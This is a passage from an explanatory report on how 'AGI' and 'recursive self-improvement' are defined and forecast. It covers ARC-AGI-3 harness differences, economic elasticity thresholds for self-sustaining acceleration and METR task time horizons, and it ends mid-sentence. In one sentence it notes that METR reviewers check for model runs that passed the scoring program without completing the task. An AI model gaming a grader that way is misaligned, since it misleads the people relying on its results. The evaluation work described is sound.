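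*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a third definition, an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from decades of data on how people's test scores vary together. They are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.

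Each ability is worth ten points, which the battery divides among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. If sᵢ is the fraction of the points that a system earns for ability i, then

AGI score = 10% × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀)

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

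Equal weighting gives a point the same value whichever ability it comes from. A system that scores 90% in every ability gets 90% overall, and so does one that is perfect in nine abilities but cannot form lasting memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that amnesia would badly impair the second system, and they recommend looking at the whole profile of scores.

The weights also depend on how finely the theory divides the mind. Earlier versions of Cattell–Horn–Carroll treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability. GPT-5 scored 0 points for storage, 4 for retrieval, and 53 for the other eight abilities. Merging storage and retrieval into one ability, scored at their average of 2, would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61% (55 points out of 90) without any change in what it can do.

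None of this affects the verdict at the top, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks in everything, whatever the weights. But it matters to anyone who uses the score as a measure of progress. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line would reach 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so the line can't be used to predict when that ability will arrive. As with the Metaculus checklists, the date depends on when the last requirement is met.

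Memory is also where Brockman's view differs most clearly from this definition. He told Stratechery that whether a system remembers through its internal weights or by writing on a scratchpad is a detail, and that the scratchpad had gone surprisingly far. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and external look-ups as workarounds that can hide a missing ability. Both sides can therefore agree about exactly what Astra does with its notes and still disagree about whether it should get the points for memory.

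The fourth definition is a list of ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, drew up for a bet about the end of 2027. They regard success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality. Many adults can do three of them: follow a new film, follow a new novel, and pick up an unfamiliar video game. Four are more specialised: write accurate short biographies, draft legal briefs without invented cases, produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The remaining three are to write a Pulitzer-quality book, write an Oscar-quality screenplay, and make a Nobel-quality scientific discovery.

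Only seven tasks are below prize standard, so nobody can reach eight without at least one achievement that almost no human could manage. Forrester's objection that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI is therefore fair. Marcus thought that no system had solved more than four of the tasks in 2025, and perhaps none. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that he granted Astra one or two, but this anonymous news summary is a weak source, and the only one for his verdict. If Astra formalized the proposed Navier–Stokes proof as OpenAI describes, it could probably pass at least the task about translating proofs.

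| Definition | What it measures | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Performance at paid work, with high autonomy | Not shown |
| Levels of AGI | Rank among skilled adults over many non-physical tasks | At least Emerging, perhaps Competent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human cognitive abilities | Probably not, because of long-term memory |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten tasks, some at prize standard | No |

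The verdicts in the last column are judgements based on published evidence. The third is the least certain because neither Brockman nor Huang gave a score on that battery of tests. More testing would not make the four verdicts agree, because a model could improve enormously at office work and still have no lasting memory, or write a great novel and still be a poor accountant.

### The same test, run two ways

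People can agree on a definition and a benchmark and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. OpenAI's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, then plan how to reach the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions on each level as its human baseline.

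ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two versions of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In the standard harness, every company's model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

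| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest setting without it. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Suppose a forecaster had been asked in August whether any model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. The question has a named test, a threshold and a deadline, but a clairvoyant who knew every number in the table would still have had to ask which harness the question's author meant. Resolution criteria for a benchmark need to specify the harness, the reasoning setting, any spending limit, and who runs the test.

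There are good arguments for both versions. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so preserving the model's reasoning seems the fairer comparison with human players. OpenAI had already argued for this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of a game there, while no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness. ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and that a future AGI ought to be able to cope with it. It now plans to publish both scores. Many outlets mistakenly mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web, which had made the same mistake, later pointed out that the proper comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%.

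Even the higher score doesn't establish that Astra meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, and it calls the result a major milestone. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. ARC Prize has maintained since it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

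### Refine the term, qualify it, or drop it

Many researchers respond to this confusion by trying to improve the concept. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that concepts determine what a science has to explain and what counts as progress, so a field without a clear notion of intelligence will struggle to build on its own results. He doesn't expect a universal definition, but suggests that debates would improve if each facet of intelligence had its own term, as in Chalmers's subscript gambit. In 2023, a group of researchers considered GPT-4 an early version of AGI because it could do such a wide range of things, while Yann LeCun has rated AI systems below a house cat because they plan and reason badly. These opinions need not conflict if performance and reasoning have separate terms.

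Aguilera Briones doubts that refining definitions can end the dispute. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are essentially contested. Competent users keep disagreeing about how to apply these concepts, even when no one is confused, because the concepts both describe and praise. To call something a work of art is partly to say that it deserves a certain kind of attention. "Intelligence" works in a similar way, so Aguilera Briones predicts that better evidence about AI systems will not settle the argument by itself. He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions.

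He proposes that anyone claiming AGI has arrived should name the definition they are using, and that we ask who wrote that definition, who benefits from the verdict, who can check it and who may revise it. He tried this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim was supported under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychometrics or efficient learning. He could not reach a verdict under the economic definition without data on whether AI was replacing workers. He selected and scored the definitions himself, so the exercise illustrates the method but doesn't validate it.

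Astra has already cast doubt on one of those verdicts. The argument that current systems don't learn efficiently cited a 2025 contest on an earlier ARC benchmark, in which the best entry scored 24%. Three months after his paper, Astra was learning new games in fewer moves than most people. Evidence can therefore change the answer once someone has fixed the definition. But ARC Prize still did not call Astra AGI, and people with other definitions had no reason to change their minds, roughly as Gallie's account predicts.

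The questions about interests are useful for the September claims. Huang sells GPUs, and *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he promised more of them when he made his announcement. Marcus has publicly bet that AI will fail his list. These interests don't make either man wrong, but a reader should know about them before adopting either man's standard.

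In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) argue that "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the people offering them. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. In their view, the promise of AGI makes it more credible that software will fix homelessness or the climate, and gives politicians and executives an excuse not to work on these problems now. They advise asking anyone who invokes AGI which social or political problems the talk is helping to cover up.

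Part of their case relies on describing chatbots as programs that are good at only one thing, predicting words. That description was already doubtful in 2025, because predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about the world, and Astra's results make it very hard to defend. The point about interests doesn't depend on that description. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler reports that Brockman has since described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggers anything in a contract. Declaring its arrival therefore has fewer consequences for OpenAI than it once would have.

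Helen Toner, who works on AI policy and once sat on OpenAI's board, would also drop the term "AGI", though she takes the prospect of radically more capable AI seriously. She recommends naming the event that would change things and explaining why it would. Examples are fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. This is the best of the proposals for forecasting, because each milestone is closer to a question that a judge could settle. Toner accepts that it has a practical limit, since the term will stay in common use for years and already appears in old forecasts and bets that someone will have to resolve. For those, Aguilera Briones's rule is the next best option.

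### When vagueness becomes expensive

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has compared the problem to driving to the Bay Area. A driver starting far away can head for the region and doesn't need to know whether the destination is San Francisco or San Jose until they get there.

Toner makes the same point. Researchers began using "AGI" in the early 2000s to distinguish it from programs that did one thing, such as filtering spam. AI was then far from meeting any definition of the term, so the differences between definitions hardly mattered. AI has gained its abilities at different times, so it now meets some definitions but falls well short of the rest.

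The formula for the verbal part of a disagreement shows how this affects a forecast. Suppose two forecasters agree on the chance of AGI under a lenient reading and under a strict one, but, like Ana and Ben, one gives the lenient reading a weight of 0.75 and the other gives it 0.25. Their answers then differ by half the difference between the two chances. The numbers below are invented.

| Forecast | Lenient reading | Strict reading | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap |
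|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2006, AGI by 2010 | 2% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |
| Made in late 2026, AGI by the end of 2027 | 90% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Made in late 2026, AGI by 2100 | 98% | 90% | 96% | 92% | 4 points |

Vagueness matters little when no reading of a question will come true by the deadline, or when the deadline is so distant that every reading probably will. It matters most when some readings would come true by the deadline and others only later, as with forecasts about the next few years. A question can therefore become worse over time even if its wording stays the same. In 2006, a careful definition of AGI would have improved the forecast for 2010 by at most one percentage point, and the effort would have been better spent on something else.

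Agreeing on a definition would resolve only part of the disagreement about AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that even coworkers with similar backgrounds, the same definition and the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will come.

Whether the State of AI Report's prediction of "AGI 2027" comes true depends heavily on the definition of AGI. The report came out on 8 October 2026, five weeks after Astra. By Brockman's definition, the prediction had already come true, but by the charter's it could easily fail. The same list contains much better forecasts, such as one that a month of working for customers will be enough to halve an agent's failure rate on new tasks, with no change to the underlying model. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also shows that vague forecasts tend to be hard to grade. In 2018 the report predicted that deep learning would continue to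 dominate the discussion without major alternatives appearing. A year later it graded this as partly right, commenting that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

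## Self-improvement redefined as the strength of a feedback loop

Like "AGI", "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is defined so variously that AI already meets some definitions and is far from meeting others. AI companies use the term to describe their own progress, and prominent forecasts depend on it. In September 2026, nine economists set the term aside and asked how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Their answer is a number with a threshold, so people can disagree about something definite.

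### Sixty years of definitions

Tom Cunningham, the economist who traced disagreement about AI's economic effects to "the AI, not the economics", now works at METR. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes 28 publications in chronological order and charts the terms they use. Most of the writers quoted coined a term that nobody else took up.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", described a "seed AI" built to understand and modify itself. In 2010 Chalmers argued that AI more intelligent than people would lead to AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. His argument depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases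 in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Economists added definitions based on growth, which differ widely in how much growth they require. William Nordhaus used "Singularity" for economic growth above 20% a year, while Philippe Aghion and colleagues used "singularities" for intelligence or output that grows without limit in finite time. A small oil-producing country can exceed 20% in an exceptional year, but no physical system can meet Aghion and colleagues' definition.

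The recent entries mostly concern AI research itself, and people now use "RSI" in three ways. Some apply it to any feedback, where AI helps make better AI. Others reserve it for full autonomy, where AI builds its successor without people. A third group requires accelerating growth, where each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

### Has it begun?

If any feedback counts, recursive self-improvement (RSI) is already happening. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors". FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's February announcement that its coding system, Codex, was speeding up the research behind the next version of Codex. This reading is so broad that it would also include a blacksmith who uses a hammer to forge a better hammer.

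If recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires full autonomy, it has not happened yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) applies the term to a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds, "We are not there yet".

Favaro and Clark report that in May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, although this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

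Claude is also very good at experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train a real model.

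Claude is weaker at deciding what to do. Favaro and Clark collected 129 moments at which a researcher was about to take an unproductive detour, and asked various models for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

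If RSI means accelerating growth, people disagree about whether it has begun. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that RSI needs a closed loop in which each model yields bigger gains than the last and no friction builds up. He expects a lot of friction because agents are good at improving a single score but bad at balancing many goals, a thousand similar agents tend to try similar ideas, and people still have to ration computing power. He therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

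Anthropic's data can't settle this, because they mostly measure how much AI helps now. Suppose writing code takes up half of a research project and AI makes that half eight times faster. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/16 of its original time, so it runs only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Favaro and Clark report such a bottleneck at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

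Companies also switch between the readings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic saw signs of AI "speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called that process recursive self-improvement (RSI). A month later, Anthropic's definition required full autonomy. Later in June, Clark distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, in which AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI labs' productivity gains compound. Clark's adjectives separate two senses of the term, as the numbers do in Chalmers's subscript gambit.

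OpenAI also uses the term to mean different things. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* says that its "Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) team" automates research work and improves researchers' productivity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company also talks of "full RSI", which it does not yet know how to achieve safely. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of RSI in current systems, but calls the potential for RSI "distant". Both statements can be true, because the article uses the term for a system that manages its own improvement indefinitely.

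### Doing without the term

Cunningham and his colleague Parker Whitfill explain in a note for METR why their paper with seven other economists does not use RSI as a technical term. Everyone agrees the term refers to feedback from what models can do to how quickly models improve. But Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, apply it to any such feedback, while Lambert requires faster-than-exponential growth and Favaro and Clark require full autonomy. Whitfill and Cunningham thought their own technical definition would add to the confusion.

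This applies the method of elimination, which would end an argument over whether RSI began with Codex if both sides agreed about what Codex did and what people still had to do. Lambert and Anthropic would still disagree. Both accept that AI now does much of the engineering and that people still direct the research, but Anthropic thinks the gains are likely to compound, while Lambert expects them to run into friction. They differ over how much more research a lab gets from a more capable model, which a lab could measure.

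### The threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define four things that people often run together:

- A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies have one.
- Research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still do the work, for example because regulation requires it.
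- Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI systems are enough to make progress speed up, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute.
- An intelligence explosion occurs when AI capabilities become infinite in finite time.

Their paper is about the third of these, self-sustaining acceleration. Whether it occurs depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more fertilizer gives a farmer 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertilizer is 0.5.

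Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Let C be the capability of AI models, and Ȧ the amount A rises each year. The level of A affects Ȧ in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, which is the self-feedback loop. Better algorithms also make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms, which is the core loop. A 1% rise in A changes C, which in turn changes Ȧ, so the strength of the core loop is the elasticity of C with respect to A times the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to C.

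Writing ε(Y, X) for the elasticity of Y to X, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of A is Ȧ divided by A. If A rises by 1% and Ȧ rises by more than 1%, the growth rate rises. If Ȧ rises by exactly 1%, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If Ȧ rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls toward zero, although A keeps rising.

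Suppose, as an invented example, that the self-feedback elasticity is 0.4 and a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8%. If 1% more capability raises discoveries by 0.5%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows. If 1% more capability instead raises discoveries by 0.9%, the total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and progress accelerates. The table shows how long each tenfold gain in efficiency would take if A were tripling every year at the start and the elasticities stayed constant.

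| Total elasticity | First tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.00 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.12 | 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

The three cases look similar for the first two years, so someone watching only the pace of progress would struggle to tell them apart. In the last row, each wait is 24% shorter than the one before, and infinitely many such waits add up to 7.6 years. With constant elasticities, then, self-sustaining acceleration leads to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two because they expect the elasticities to change, which may well make an acceleration temporary.

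### Why automation need not cause an explosion

Good inferred an explosion from the premise that a machine could design better machines. But that condition leaves open whether people take part in the research. A lab with no human researchers could have a total elasticity of 0.8. Suppose its first AI designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, with each later gain half the size of the last. The machines would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first one. Chalmers's proportionality thesis was an attempt to supply the missing premise, and the elasticities quantify it.

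A lab could also be above the threshold while people still choose every research question, if better models make those people productive enough. Favaro and Clark's definition would not count this as RSI, although it is much closer to what Good was worried about than a fully automated lab whose progress dies out.

History gives some reason to expect fizzling. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the self-feedback elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI will be different only if the core loop makes up the shortfall.

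A shortage of computing power might prevent that. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assume that someone has invented an AI that can replace any AI researcher, and ask what happens if the lab gets no more chips. The answer depends on whether research labor and compute are substitutes, in which case extra AI researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing cleverer experiments, or complements, in which case the lack of chips holds the researchers back.

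Let φ be the self-feedback elasticity and λ the elasticity of discoveries to research effort. If labor and compute are easy to substitute, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If they are complements, it requires φ > 1. But φ > 1 would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

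They estimated how substitutable the two are from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity of substitution measures how far a lab shifts from staff to compute when staff become relatively more expensive. Values above 1 mean substitutes, and values below 1 mean complements. Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation in two ways:

| What researchers combine with their labor | Estimated elasticity of substitution | Conclusion |
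|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | Strong substitutes |
| Experiments close to the size of the best models | −0.10 | Near-perfect complements |

A negative value is impossible in economic theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the best models grew so fast that experiments of comparable size became more expensive. Labs bought much more compute per employee over this period. If the amount of compute matters, they appear to have substituted it for labor as it got cheaper, but if large experiments matter, they appear to have bought more compute because they had no alternative.

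Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An incorrect ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be far off if it changed. Even with better data, the conclusion would depend on whether "compute" is defined as chips or large experiments, because an explosion is plausible under only one of those definitions.

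### 15% needed, 9% estimated

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how close AI is to the threshold. They rewrite the condition as a product of three terms that has to exceed 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates suggest that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so this term is set to 1.

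For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale based on many benchmarks. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute is multiplied by 2.7. If better algorithms help as much as an equivalent amount of extra compute, this term is about 6.5.

Nobody has measured the middle term, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would have to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. This means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research at least 15% more productive.

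To compare this with reality, they use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI provided no speed-up at the start, and they use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll for the end. That works out to 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken 15% per point, or a 9.4-fold gain in total.

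The 9% could easily be too high. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate such estimates. It covers the work people do with AI, which is only part of what research needs. It is also for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the condition depends on the current rate. If the first eight points had made research only 20% more productive, the rest of the fourfold gain would have come from the last eight, at 16% per point, which is slightly above the threshold. That split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon.

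The 15% is no firmer. It rests on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and Cunningham and colleagues list others. Keeping their remaining values, those estimates give the following thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, which is from 2026 and covers all parts of model development, AI would already be past the threshold at 9% per point. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than before, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calibration is useful mainly for showing which measurements would change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues ask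 AI companies to publish several of them, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running models.

### Narrow skill and temporary spurts

By Carnap's criteria, self-sustaining acceleration is a much more exact concept than RSI. It is also fruitful, because it connects the dispute to quantities that labs can measure. It is less clear whether the concept tracks what people care about.

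One difficulty is that the calculation needs a single index of capability, and the result depends on which benchmarks the index includes. An index of coding tests could rise quickly while one that covered medicine and law rose slowly. Stretching or compressing the index doesn't affect the result, because it changes two of the elasticities in opposite ways and leaves their product the same.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms and so form part of the feedback loop, from broad ones, which contribute to the wider economy and are outside the loop. Broad capabilities accelerate only if enough of the progress in algorithms carries over to them. One can check this by adding the percentage change in the carry-over for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency to the total elasticity. In the invented example with a total of 1.12, if the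 carry-over shrinks by 0.2% for each 1% rise, the sum is 0.92. Because this is below 1, progress in broad capabilities slows down even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

A narrow acceleration could well happen, because models improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and the core loop consists largely of such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it might lead to a broad one later, for instance if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

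AI may also speed up only some parts of training a model. If two steps each account for half the cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and no further. In a METR experiment, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. A short burst of growth can therefore cross the threshold.

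The definition also holds outside inputs fixed, which excludes much of what drives progress. AI companies spend their revenue and their investors' money on more chips, which lead to better models and attract more money. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in a larger version of their model but calibrate only the version without them. So AI progress could speed up for years without meeting their condition. Favaro and Clark report that the length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling every four months instead of every seven. Training compute and staff were growing too, so this acceleration isn't evidence of a self-sustaining one.

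This makes it hard for a forecasting question about the concept to pass the clarity test. Labs will keep adding chips and staff, so even a clairvoyant would have to work out what would have happened if they had not. A question writer would need to name a study that estimates the elasticities and accept its method.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at nearly the same threshold from the mathematics of stability. An epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case, and Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

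R = χa / σ

Here a is the boost that a more capable model could give to research, χ is the fraction of that boost that reaches the next model after testing and training, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements amplify if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Dividing the strength of the core loop by 1 minus the self-feedback elasticity puts the economists' condition in the same form. The invented examples then give 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 and 0.72 / 0.6 = 1.2.

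Burtsev adds the time it takes to turn one model's discoveries into the next model. However much a lab spends, a small gain can grow at a rate of at most ln R divided by this delay. If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. A lab could therefore cross the threshold without anyone noticing for some time.

The threshold may also apply to the industry rather than to any one company. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Neither would cross the threshold alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. A forecasting question about whether "any single lab" has reached self-sustaining acceleration would not count this case.

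Burtsev's simulations suggest that people may care too much about the threshold. With no feedback, the model reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. In a scenario where R never reaches 1, feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In another, R rises slightly above 1 and drops back before AGI arrives, but AGI still comes after 13 years and superintelligence after 25. Burtsev offers these as illustrations with assumed values, not as forecasts. The no-feedback baseline is also doubtful, because it places AGI in 2050 based on the LEAP median. LEAP's experts presumably expected AI to help with research, so the simulations count some of the feedback twice.

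### From autonomy to acceleration

The best-known forecast in this area concerns autonomy. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave "no-human-involved AI R&D" a probability of at least 60% by the end of 2028, and The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave it 30% by 2027. Clark described a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Axios described the forecast as one about a model that fully trains its successor, which is a stronger claim, because a company could have a system capable of building its successor and choose not to let it do so.

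Cunningham and colleagues cite Clark's forecast and a METR study from August 2025 as evidence for acceleration. In the METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. None of these forecasts is a probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because Clark's is about who can do the research and the METR forecasts include growth from buying more chips.

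Getting from Clark's forecast to a probability of self-sustaining acceleration requires two more estimates, the probability of acceleration if AI can do the research alone and the probability if it cannot. A forecaster who accepts Clark's 60% and puts these at 50% and 10% gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Another who also accepts the 60%, but thinks a shortage of compute would hold back automated labs too, might use 10% for both and get 0.10. Their results differ only because they disagree about whether acceleration would follow once AI can build its successor, which Good thought was beyond question.

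## Task length and milestones for automated AI research

Outsiders can test whether a model completes a given task, but they can't observe how much more research a lab gets from a better model. METR used such tests to build the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Most of the tasks involve software and machine learning, so forecasters use the measure to estimate when AI will be able to do AI research without people.

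### From task times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed the scoring program without completing the task.

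Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If t is the length of a task and H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

where k determines how steeply success falls. H is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 0.8.

A model's time horizons at different success rates can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The curve through those two points has a k of about 0.8. It gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

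A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

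In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

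Steady doubling makes it possible to work out what a vague definition costs. If two versions of a measure differ by a factor r, and both double every D months, they reach any given length

D × log₂ r

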